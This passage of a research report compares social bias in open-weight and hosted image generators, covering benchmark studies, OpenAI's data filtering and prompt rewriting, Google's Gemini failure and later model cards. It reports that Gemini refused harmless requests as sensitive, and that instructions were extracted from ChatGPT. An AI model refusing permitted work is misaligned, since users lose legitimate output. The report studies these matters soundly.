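*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, the most recent comparison, seems at first to favour open-weight models by a wide margin. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), from the Korean university KAIST, tested four proprietary models (GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro) and two open-weight ones (FLUX.1-dev and SDXL). They don't say how they accessed the models.

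The researchers used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, that each describe two people without revealing who did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab outside a Walmart, and one of them is struggling with the app. The researchers call a picture biased if it shows the grandfather struggling, counter-biased if it shows the grandson struggling, and neutral if it doesn't make clear who is struggling. They asked each model for a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and one of four researchers judged each picture. In an earlier trial on 390 pictures, the researchers had agreed almost perfectly.

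The proprietary models produced biased photographs 25.9% of the time on average. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The two open-weight models produced biased pictures less than 4% of the time, and 93.6% of their pictures were neutral.

Park and colleagues attribute this result mainly to FLUX.1-dev and SDXL following the prompts poorly, so they don't treat it as good news about open-weight models. Given a Korean prompt, the two models sometimes produced Japanese-style pictures or unrelated food. A picture of food contains no stereotype of grandfathers, so a generator that ignored every prompt would get the best possible score.

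A fairer question is what happens when a picture does take a side. If $b$ is the share of biased pictures and $n$ the share of neutral ones, the stereotyped share of the pictures that take a side is

$$s = \frac{b}{1-n}$$

A generator that assigned the roles at random would score 0.5. Only 54 of the 840 pictures from the two open-weight models were either stereotyped or anti-stereotyped. Of these, 32 were stereotyped, so $s$ is 0.59. The average of the published rates for the four proprietary models is also 0.59, so the apparent advantage of the open-weight models disappears. But 54 pictures are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true value for the open-weight models could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.72.

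The same sum changes the result for comics:

| Proprietary models | Took a side | Stereotyped share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 38% | 70% |
| Storyboards | 62% | 59% |
| Comics | 82% | 54% |

Comics contained more stereotypes than photographs because they more often showed who did what, not because they favoured the stereotype more when they did. About 44% of the comics were stereotyped, compared with about 26% of the photographs. The share that went against the stereotype was also much higher among comics.

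This sum doesn't measure some stereotypes that appear in the details of pictures. When a truck driver failed to help at a church event, the pictures showed confusion or incompetence as the reason, but when an optometrist failed to help, they showed a busy schedule. A model must be able to depict a story to produce such details, so the weaker models are likely to look better here too.

### The same prompts on better-matched models

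*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. The benchmark used 1,831 underspecified prompts, with three pictures per prompt, to test two open-weight models (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Qwen-Image) and two hosted ones (GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2). The researchers ran the open-weight models on their own hardware and used the hosted ones through their APIs. Another model, Qwen3-VL, scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed a known stereotype, and judged whether the picture matched the prompt.

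| Model | Release | Stereotype score | Pictures matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Open weights | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | Open weights | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | Hosted | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Hosted | 3.16 | 98.2% |

The open-weight pair and the hosted pair both average 3.3, and the highest and lowest scores both belong to hosted models. Knowing whether a model is open-weight or hosted is therefore almost no help in predicting its score here.

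Dai and colleagues kept only prompts on which Qwen-Image tended to show a stereotype. This probably raises Qwen-Image's score, and it means the results describe difficult prompts rather than typical ones. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession. Its score excludes these requests, and it is not known what it would have drawn for them.

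They handle poor prompt-following better than the KAIST study in another part of their work, where they test ways of reducing stereotypes in Qwen-Image. The score they use there is

$$S = 100 \times \text{mean}\left[Y_i\left(1 - \frac{b_i}{5}\right)\right]$$

where $b_i$ is the stereotype score of picture $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the picture matches the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. An irrelevant picture earns nothing, however harmless it is. They didn't publish this score for all four generators, which would have been the most useful number for comparing them.

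Another test used prompts that ask for the opposite of a stereotype. For scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's default pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar problem. The test did not include GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2, so it's unclear whether hosted models, which match ordinary prompts well, are also better at following prompts that go against a stereotype.

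### Why these tests can't isolate the form of release

The set-ups differ in nearly every respect that might affect the pictures.

| Test | Open-weight models | Hosted models | Pictures made | Route to the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E | 2022 | Probably the website |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 | DALL·E 2 | 2023 | API |
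| Naik and Nushi | Stable Diffusion 1 | DALL·E 2 | By August 2023 | API |
| Choi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.0 | July–August 2024 | Not stated |
| Park and colleagues | SDXL, FLUX.1-dev | Two from OpenAI, two from Google | 2026 | Not stated |
| Dai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Qwen-Image | GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 | 2026 | API |

Differences in the models' ages can confound these comparisons. The KAIST study compared open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with proprietary ones from 2025 and 2026. Versions of a single open-weight model can differ nearly as much as an open and a closed one. In *Stable Bias*, the scaled entropy fell by 0.12 from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 2, and by another 0.14 from Stable Diffusion 2 to DALL·E 2, so the size of DALL·E 2's disadvantage depends heavily on which version it is compared with. Luo and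 colleagues found that all the models they tested except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced on sex but weak on race, although their scoring is generous.

Fine-tuning adds to the differences among open-weight models. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models from Hugging Face, all descended from Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their images depended on how people had adapted them. Two models could differ on gender without differing in the same way on race. No single open-weight model can therefore represent the whole group, and the same is true of Midjourney among hosted services.

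Failing to follow prompts can make a model look less biased in some tests and more biased in others. A model that ignores half of the prompt can look unbiased in a test about who does what, as SDXL did. But in a test that asks for "a male receptionist", ignoring the word "male" looks like stereotyping.

The interface is harder to deal with. Suppose $r(M, w)$ is the rate of stereotyped pictures from model $M$ with the provider's software around it, and $r(M, 0)$ is the rate from the bare model. A typical test compares a wrapped hosted model $H$ with a bare open-weight model $O$. The difference it finds has two parts:

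$$r(H,w) - r(O,0) = \big[r(H,w) - r(H,0)\big] + \big[r(H,0) - r(O,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the provider's software, such as prompt rewriting. The second is the difference between the models themselves, including their age, training data and capability. Outsiders can measure the left side but can't separate it into these two parts, because they can't run the hosted model without the provider's software and so can't measure $r(H,0)$.

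A balanced result from a hosted service could therefore come from a well-trained model or from software that rewrites prompts well. Publishing the weights would give everyone the better pictures if the balance comes from the model, but otherwise it could release a model worse than the one people can already download.

### A test that would separate them

Storing a model's weights on a company's server doesn't change the images the model generates. People who ask whether hosting reduces stereotypes might want to know what the software around a model does, or whether companies that host their models end up with better ones. These two questions need separate tests.

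To measure the effect of the software around a model, a researcher could take a model that is available both as a download and as a service, such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein. The researcher would send the same prompts to a private copy with nothing added, to the company's API and to an app built on the model, all in the same weeks and with the same settings. Because the weights are the same, any difference beyond chance would have to come from the surrounding software. If a service shows its rewritten prompts, the researcher could run them on the private copy. If the private copy's images then matched the service's, rewriting would be the cause of the difference.

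To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55% women for one occupation, the researcher would need about 390 pictures in each arm. Naik and Nushi's 50 per prompt are enough to find extreme skews but would miss most differences of this size.

Comparing the companies is harder, because more pictures don't make up for having few systems. Choi and colleagues made 1,800 pictures but tested only one open-weight system and two hosted ones, and one hosted system overrepresented women relative to the real figure while the other underrepresented them. A better test would include perhaps ten models of each kind, released within a few months of each other. The researcher would first measure how well each model follows prompts that name a gender and a race, and compare only models with similar results. The main test would use identically worded prompts for many occupations with different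 shares of women. Raters wouldn't know which system had made a picture, and the researcher would report refusals and irrelevant pictures separately instead of counting them as neutral.

Even this would test the hosted models together with their providers' software. OpenAI and Google could show how much prompt rewriting affects the results by running the same prompts with and without it and publishing both sets. An outside auditor could do the same if the companies granted access to the model without that software.

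## What hosted services have disclosed and changed

Only OpenAI and Google can run their models without the software around them, so their own documents are the best evidence of what that software does. OpenAI has published several sets of figures since 2022, some of them unflattering, and Google has publicly explained one major failure. Both companies' more recent documents contain much less about who appears in the pictures.

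### How a filter removed women from DALL·E 2's training data

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from its dataset. It wanted to catch nearly all of them, so it set the filters to discard anything doubtful. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule.

To study the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full dataset produced more images of men than of women, while the copy trained on the filtered dataset produced almost only images of men.

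OpenAI suggests two reasons why its filters removed a larger share of the images of women than of men. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the filters may have been more likely to flag a picture if it showed a woman. A count of words in the captions confirmed the disparity, since filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, but the count can't distinguish between the two reasons.

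If the two words were equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 47.8% of their combined total afterwards (0.86 ÷ 1.80). That shift seems too small to explain why images of chief executives went from mostly male to almost all male. Perhaps the filters removed an unusually large share of images of women in business settings, or training exaggerated a small difference. OpenAI gave no counts for the chief executives, so outsiders can't tell how big the change was.

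OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images extra weight in training. It explains the idea with a dataset of cats and dogs in equal numbers, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For the real dataset, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the full or the filtered version, and turned the guess into a weight:

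$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, the image gets a weight of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both versions of the dataset, by Bayes' rule the weight estimates how much more common that kind of image is in the full version than in the other. Weighting the images this way roughly restores the original mix, and nobody has to decide in advance which groups to protect.

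OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier. A very good one might have learned the filter's exact rule, which would have given the same weight to every image that passed. A weak one treats similar images alike, so the remaining images of women can make up for the discarded ones.

With the weights, the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one rising and the other falling. OpenAI mixes up the order of the two words here, so it's unclear which rose. The filtered model also produced images much closer to the unfiltered model's.

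OpenAI was trying only to undo the amplification of bias that its own filter had caused, with the training data as its baseline. The unfiltered model already drew too many male chief executives by most standards, and OpenAI left that problem for later.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI reports that this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. Developers of open-weight models face the same trade-off when they filter for sexual content, and a user who downloads the weights can't make up for the removed images without training the model further.

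### The claim of a twelvefold improvement

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a second change to DALL·E 2, this time "at the system level". It applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. The aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked.

The only result OpenAI gave for its change to DALL·E 2 was that users were "12x more likely" to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If this compares two percentages, the first can't have been higher than about 8.3%, because twelve times anything more would exceed 100%, so the pictures were very uniform before the change. But the figure doesn't show how diverse they were afterwards. A twelvefold rise could be from 1% to 12%, which would mean the technique still failed most of the time, or from 8% to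 96%, which would mean it almost always worked.

The measure also doesn't match OpenAI's stated aim. Users might see a set of ten firefighters with one Asian person as diverse, but well over half of the world's people live in Asia. To test that aim, OpenAI would have had to count the people in the pictures and compare each group's share with world population figures.

The change caused trouble for some users. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in July 2022 someone making a storyboard complained on OpenAI's developer forum that a character's ethnicity kept changing from picture to picture. A random ethnicity may be fine for a single picture of a firefighter, but a story needs the same firefighter in every frame.

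### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

When DALL·E 3 came out in October 2023, users typed a request into ChatGPT, which wrote a longer, more detailed prompt and sent only that prompt to the image model. OpenAI could therefore influence how people were depicted by changing its instructions to ChatGPT.

OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when a request left the details open. It made this change after a trial with early users, in which most of the people in the pictures were white, young and female. OpenAI illustrates the effect with portraits of a veterinarian from before and after the change.

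Rewriting works because DALL·E 3 follows detailed descriptions well, but OpenAI lists several side effects. A rewritten prompt can change the user's meaning, introduce ChatGPT's own biases or fail to match what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. In one of OpenAI's examples, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the park.

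Describing one person's ethnicity in a prompt can also change how another person in the image looks, and the effect varies by ethnicity. OpenAI tested a concert scene with a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too. When it described him as African, her appearance didn't change in the same way. A program that rewrites prompts to specify one person's ethnicity may therefore have to specify everyone's.

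OpenAI compared six versions of the system. ChatGPT used the new instructions in some versions and the old ones in others. Some versions also passed the prompt to a second language model, which rewrote it again.

| Second rewrite | Score with old instructions | Score with new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No second rewrite | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

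OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0. Tuning the instructions had raised the score by 3.2 points, while a second rewrite by GPT-4 would have raised it by 10.8 even with the old instructions. The highest-scoring version, at 77.1, used GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4.

OpenAI explains the choice by "latency, performance, and user experience trade-offs". A second rewrite makes people wait longer and may also change something they cared about. These are reasonable concerns for a company selling a product. But hosting allows fast correction only if the host is willing to make it, and OpenAI launched without a higher-scoring correction that it had ready.

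The scores combine several tasks that represent OpenAI's idea of good behaviour. OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that the system handled 64% of requests properly. The demographic tests also looked at the rewritten prompts, checking whether ChatGPT added gender and race where it should, and in what proportions. A better prompt should lead to more varied pictures, but the table doesn't show by how much.

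"Popular AI", by Derek Leben and Vincent Conitzer, describes a later version of the instructions, which Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. They told ChatGPT to give each person a gender and an ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". That rule was gone by the next month. Text that a user extracts from a chatbot isn't always accurate, but if this text was, OpenAI had changed its baseline from the world's population to an equal split, and then dropped that too. Two auditors who tested DALL·E 3 a few weeks apart could have tested different systems.

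In January 2024 a developer using the API asked for a picture of a child called Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified. Some of the annoyance at rewriting is unrelated to diversity. Popular AI also cites a study, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2.

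OpenAI's API now returns the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". Auditors can use it to see whether an image of a South Asian woman doctor resulted from the rewriting or from the image model, but they still can't see the instructions that guide the rewriting.

### Gemini's mistake in February 2024

Google added a feature for generating pictures of people to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model, and switched it off three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had been sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

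The day after that report, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google wanted Gemini to work for users all over the world, so it had tuned the app to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. Raghavan wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended, refusing harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

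A rule that checks only whether a prompt names a race can easily lead to the first mistake. Neither "a doctor" nor "a Viking" names a race, but "Viking" implies roughly what the person looked like. OpenAI's 2022 technique had the same kind of trigger, a prompt about a person that didn't specify race or gender. To avoid the mistake, a system has to work out whether the context already implies what the person should look like.

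The second mistake can make the first look deliberate. If Gemini draws a Black Viking and also refuses a request for a white family, users will reasonably suspect that Google wanted to keep white people out of its pictures. Raghavan denies this, and overcaution is a plausible explanation, since an overcautious system would be likely to refuse requests that mention race.

Raghavan doesn't explain what "tuning" meant. Google could have trained the model further, rewritten prompts, or both. He stresses that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models, which suggests that the problem lay at least partly in the software around Imagen 2. He also gives no figures, so nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini got a historical prompt wrong. The shared pictures prove that the failure happened, but they can't show how often, because people share the most ridiculous examples.

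Because Google hosts Gemini, a bad rule reached every user of the app, and Google was then able to remove it for everyone. But it did this by blocking all pictures of people in Gemini, including the good ones.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

The fullest set of demographic figures from either company is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published on 25 March 2025. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's new image generator with DALL·E 3, using underspecified prompts for individuals ("a doctor") and for groups ("three construction workers"). It ran each prompt 20 times and reported three measures:

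- the share of people in each category, over all the prompts together
- the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, which is the share of prompts that gave more than one gender, race or skin tone in 20 tries
- skew, which OpenAI measured with Shannon entropy

| Prompts for individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian, Indian or Southeast Asian | 7% | 4% |
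| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on all of OpenAI's summary measures, but its results for gender were still poor. It drew both genders for only 46% of prompts, and for the rest, all 20 images showed the same gender.

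The heterogeneity measure is also generous, because one exception in 20 is enough. If a model draws women only 5% of the time for some prompt, the chance of at least one woman in 20 pictures is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A prompt can therefore count as heterogeneous even if nearly every picture shows a man. OpenAI points out that running each prompt more often would also raise the measure.

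Entropy allows for how uneven a mixture is. With shares $p_i$, the formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For two genders it gives 0 if everyone is the same and 1 for an even split. DALL·E 3's individuals were 86% men and 14% women, so

$$H = -(0.86 \log_2 0.86 + 0.14 \log_2 0.14) \approx 0.187 + 0.397 = 0.584$$

But OpenAI's figure is 0.17. For GPT-4o the same sum gives 0.74, and OpenAI's figure is 0.27.

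OpenAI probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. That would explain the low numbers, since a prompt scores 0 if all 20 pictures show men or all 20 show women. For GPT-4o, 54% of prompts must score 0, so the other 46% would have to average about 0.59 to bring the overall figure to 0.27. A prompt with 17 pictures of one gender and three of the other scores about that, so even when GPT-4o drew both men and women for a prompt, the split was typically lopsided.

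If OpenAI did average this way, it made a good choice, because opposite skews in different jobs can't cancel each other out.

GPT-4o looks much better when asked for groups of people. Every group prompt produced both genders at least once, and 44% of the people were women. This is partly because a single picture of three construction workers can include both men and women, so a user who asks for one doctor doesn't get the same benefit.

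Representation improved more by race than by gender, but most of the gain went to Black people, whose share rose from 0% to 19%. The three Asian categories together fell from 7% to 4%. In 2022, OpenAI had aimed to match the world's population, and GPT-4o's share of Asian people moved further from that target. By 2025, OpenAI no longer used that baseline. It wrote that its data implied no single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted pictures to suit the user's location. If it does this, auditors in California and Nigeria will see different doctors for the same prompt, and neither will be able to describe the whole service from their own results.

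OpenAI also checked for the kind of mistake Gemini had made. It used prompts where history or the wording determines who should appear, such as "the founding fathers", and counted how often the people in the images had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. OpenAI ran this test alongside the diversity measures, so it could check whether more variety meant less accuracy, and GPT-4o improved on both.

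### Why OpenAI described DALL·E 3 in two ways

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and young. In 2025 it reported that 86% of DALL·E 3's individuals were men. The two documents agree about race and disagree completely about gender. (They can't disagree about age, because OpenAI didn't report it in 2025.)

Different prompts could explain much of this, because a generator can produce mostly women in everyday use and still draw mostly men when someone asks for a doctor. The 2023 finding depended at least partly on what early users asked for, and some of them must have asked for women. The 2025 prompts left gender open. Suppose 60% of the early users' pictures came from requests for a woman, 20% from requests for a man and 20% from requests that didn't specify gender. Even if the model drew men 86% of the time when gender wasn't specified,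 about 63% of all the people would be women (60 + 0.2 × 14).

These shares are invented, and they don't fit OpenAI's phrase "by default" very well, since a default should be what the model does when the prompt doesn't specify gender. But "a portrait" and "a construction worker" both leave gender unspecified, and the model could easily produce more women for one than for the other. OpenAI didn't publish the full list of prompts for either document.

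The system had also changed in between. The early users had a prototype, and OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's instructions because of what it saw. This makes the 2025 figure for race harder to explain, because the new instructions should have reduced the share of white people. ChatGPT was presumably involved in the 2025 test, since OpenAI mentions that some prompts never led it to call DALL·E 3, and it could have rewritten the rest. Perhaps it had stopped adding ancestries by then, although Choi and colleagues had found in summer 2024 that about 90% of DALL·E 3's critical care physicians were not white, which suggests that something was still adding ancestries at that time.

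DALL·E 3 most likely had no single default. Its pictures depended on the prompt, the month and ChatGPT's instructions at the time. OpenAI could have cleared this up in 2025 by explaining the reversal, but it did not mention it.

The 2023 sample was in one way better evidence that these tools spread stereotypes at scale, because it came from real user requests. The 2025 test is better at isolating the model's tendencies. OpenAI could combine the two approaches by measuring the images generated from underspecified prompts that its users actually type.

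### The American order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It cites as evidence a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. The order doesn't name either model, but according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, the examples refer to 2024 cases involving Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

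The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in the ideology it opposes. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Because it defines a language model as one that answers in natural language, its main rule doesn't cover a separate image generator. It is less clear whether the rule covers the images from a system such as GPT-4o, which generates both text and images with the same model.

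In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance to agencies titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vought (2025) tells agencies to use the guidance "where practicable" when they decide which documents to demand for image generators. Agencies can ask a vendor for its system-level prompts, the methods and results of its bias evaluations, and any changes a reseller has made to the outputs, but they should avoid asking for the weights. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the two principles in its contracts for language models.

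The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgments. A skew that comes from the training data, such as a model drawing 90% white people, isn't intentional, but an instruction the developer adds to vary ethnicity is. A company that wanted to avoid all risk would therefore leave the skew alone. The order makes an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, so a service might be allowed to rewrite prompts if it shows users the changes, even if hidden rewriting is forbidden.

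This gives American agencies a right to information that academic auditors have wanted for years, but vendors don't have to share it with anyone else. Vought also exempts models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, though staff should still check them before use. As in the EU's AI Act, open models require less documentation, on the assumption that people can examine the models themselves.

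### The cards of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs would be its key metrics for progress on gender. Neither metric appears in its next major system cards. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, is about images that break the company's rules. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to cause violations. Of these, 685 broke the rules, and its filters caught all but 27.

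In September OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Images 2.5. Its card reports how many forbidden pictures would reach the user, and breaks the results down into categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The figures were 1.09% for one version of the model and 1.41% for the other, against 1.64% for the older system. A racist caricature might count as hate, but a hundred pictures of doctors that all showed white men wouldn't fall into any of the categories. Neither card includes measurements of gender, race, skin tone or age.

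OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any demographic figures for an image model since March 2025, though it may well still measure these things privately. In that time its models have changed several times, and its users have come to make billions of pictures a week. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission in either card. The executive order could have made such figures awkward to publish, since a federal customer might see a diversity target as manipulation. Or OpenAI may have cared more about convincing fakes, which it presents in both cards as the main new danger.

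Google's cards contained no such figures even before the order. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (May 2025) says that specialists outside the development team evaluated "representation", but doesn't give their findings. Its section on known limitations covers counting objects and drawing complicated scenes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) don't report on representation. They list blurry small text and confusion between left and right as limitations, but not bias.

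Both of the Gemini cards recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes", which is quite a claim after February 2024. Google supports it with scores for the accuracy of educational pictures and infographics, but not with a test like OpenAI's, which checks whether historical figures have the right race and sex. On its product page for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind does mention evaluations of representation, again without results. (Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, whose card it updated in October, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.)

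Google also passes some of the work to its customers. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* tells developers to test their models and encourages them to follow recommended practices on fairness. Stability AI similarly made users responsible for using Stable Diffusion ethically. But a developer who finds a skew in Imagen can't retrain the model and can only change the prompts or the images it returns.

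Open-weight developers have not necessarily measured bias more than hosted services have. CompVis's warning about Stable Diffusion's white and Western defaults was franker than Google's lists of limitations, but it did not include a rate. However, CompVis also released the weights, so anyone who doubted the warning could generate a thousand images and count. A one-line statement about bias is much less of a problem when readers can test the model than when they will get no other information.

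### How far to trust a company's own tests

OpenAI's most believable findings are the ones that reflect badly on it, since it had no obvious reason to invent them. It reported that a filter reduced how often women appeared, that the launch version scored 13 points below the best one, and that a new model drew men 79% of the time. The twelvefold improvement reflects well on the company and has the least detail behind it.

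Comparisons between two versions are stronger evidence than absolute levels, provided OpenAI's classifier makes the same mistakes with both. But OpenAI chose to compare GPT-4o with its own older model, which was easy to beat on race, rather than with a rival.

An outsider could not have run the GLIDE experiment, because it required training the same model on two versions of OpenAI's private dataset. The comparison allowed OpenAI to show that the filter caused the change. Outside auditors of DALL·E 2 could have found that it depicted too many chief executives as men, but they could only have guessed at the reason.

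Researchers can no longer check the 2025 results for DALL·E 3 because OpenAI has retired the model. If OpenAI had published its prompts, the pictures and the instructions it gave ChatGPT, others could at least have recounted the pictures and tried the same prompts on newer models. Without this material, they can't tell how much of the 86% comes from a prompt list with many construction workers.

Both companies' disclosures also leave out what happens to pictures after they are generated. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its analysis of bias didn't look at how people used the pictures, although it could see the requests people typed into ChatGPT. It has published the number of images its users make, but not how many come from underspecified prompts about people. It would need that figure to estimate how many stereotyped pictures its service adds.

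## Experiments that require the model weights

Most of what researchers know about what causes skew and how to repair it comes from studying Stable Diffusion, because its weights and training data were both public.

### The amplification paradox

The finding about engineers mentioned earlier, with 25% women in Stable Diffusion's training images but only about 10% in its pictures, comes from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They searched the captions in LAION for 62 occupations and took a random sample of 500 matching images for each. Then they generated 500 pictures per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to sort the people into men and women. Their measure of amplification is

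$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For engineers this gives 40 − 25 = 15, so the output is 15 percentage points further from an equal split than the training data. Over all occupations and prompts, the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

This is puzzling, because training rewards the model for fitting its data. Seshadri and colleagues found that the captions explain most of it. About 60% of captions mention the person's gender, and they do so more often when that gender is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The images captioned just "mechanic" therefore show a larger share of men than the full set does.

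Suppose that women make up 25% of the engineers in a dataset, and that captions omit gender for 32% of the women and 70% of the men, as they do for mechanics. Women whose captions omit gender are then 8% of all the engineers (0.25 × 0.32), and men whose captions omit it are 52.5% (0.75 × 0.70), so women make up only 13% of the engineers whose captions omit gender. In the real data, women were 40% of the engineers whose captions gave a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. A prompt that says only "engineer" resembles the captions without a gender, and women were also 10% of the engineers the model generated from it.

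Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more and more like the prompts.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without a stated gender | 4.35 |
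| Any caption, with the captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

Better matching removes about two thirds of the amplification, and using the training captions as prompts removes about 95%. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the reduction because many of those captions specify a man or a woman, and the model then drew the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions that did not specify gender, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

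Some of the increase in gender skew from training data to output remains unexplained. In comparisons with the closest training captions that don't state a gender, the prompt "A photo of the face of" left 1.11 points unexplained and "A portrait photo of" left 8.72. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The researchers also excluded occupations where the skew changed direction, so a job that went from 55% women in training to 5% in the output wouldn't count. They studied only gender, so the same explanation may not apply to race.

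### What the paradox does to the claim about exaggeration

Bianchi and colleagues compared generated pictures with the American workforce, while Seshadri and colleagues compared them with the training data. If the training data already exaggerates a real imbalance, a generator can reproduce the exaggeration without adding to it. The second study therefore doesn't contradict the first one's numbers, and someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, whatever the cause.

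The idea that the network turns a mild skew into a severe one should be dropped, or at least scaled back a lot. Much of the skew seems to come from people's habit of mentioning gender in captions only when it surprises them. Although a quarter of the pictured engineers are women, training doesn't require the model to draw women in that proportion, because it fits each picture to its own caption.

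The explanation also suggests a different repair, proposed by Seshadri and colleagues, which is to rewrite training captions to look more like real prompts. If captions stopped mentioning gender, the word "engineer" would be paired with photographs of all the engineers in the data, and the share of women should rise from 10% towards 25%. The share wouldn't reach 50%, and the repair would do little for occupations where the photographs themselves are badly skewed.

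Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, made a similar comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.83 million LAION images and more than 150 occupations. They chose the training images by how well each one matched the prompt instead of by searching captions. Amplification was common by this method too, with the generated pictures more skewed than the training images for 56% of occupations, about equally skewed for 22% and less skewed for 22%.

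### The text encoder and the network

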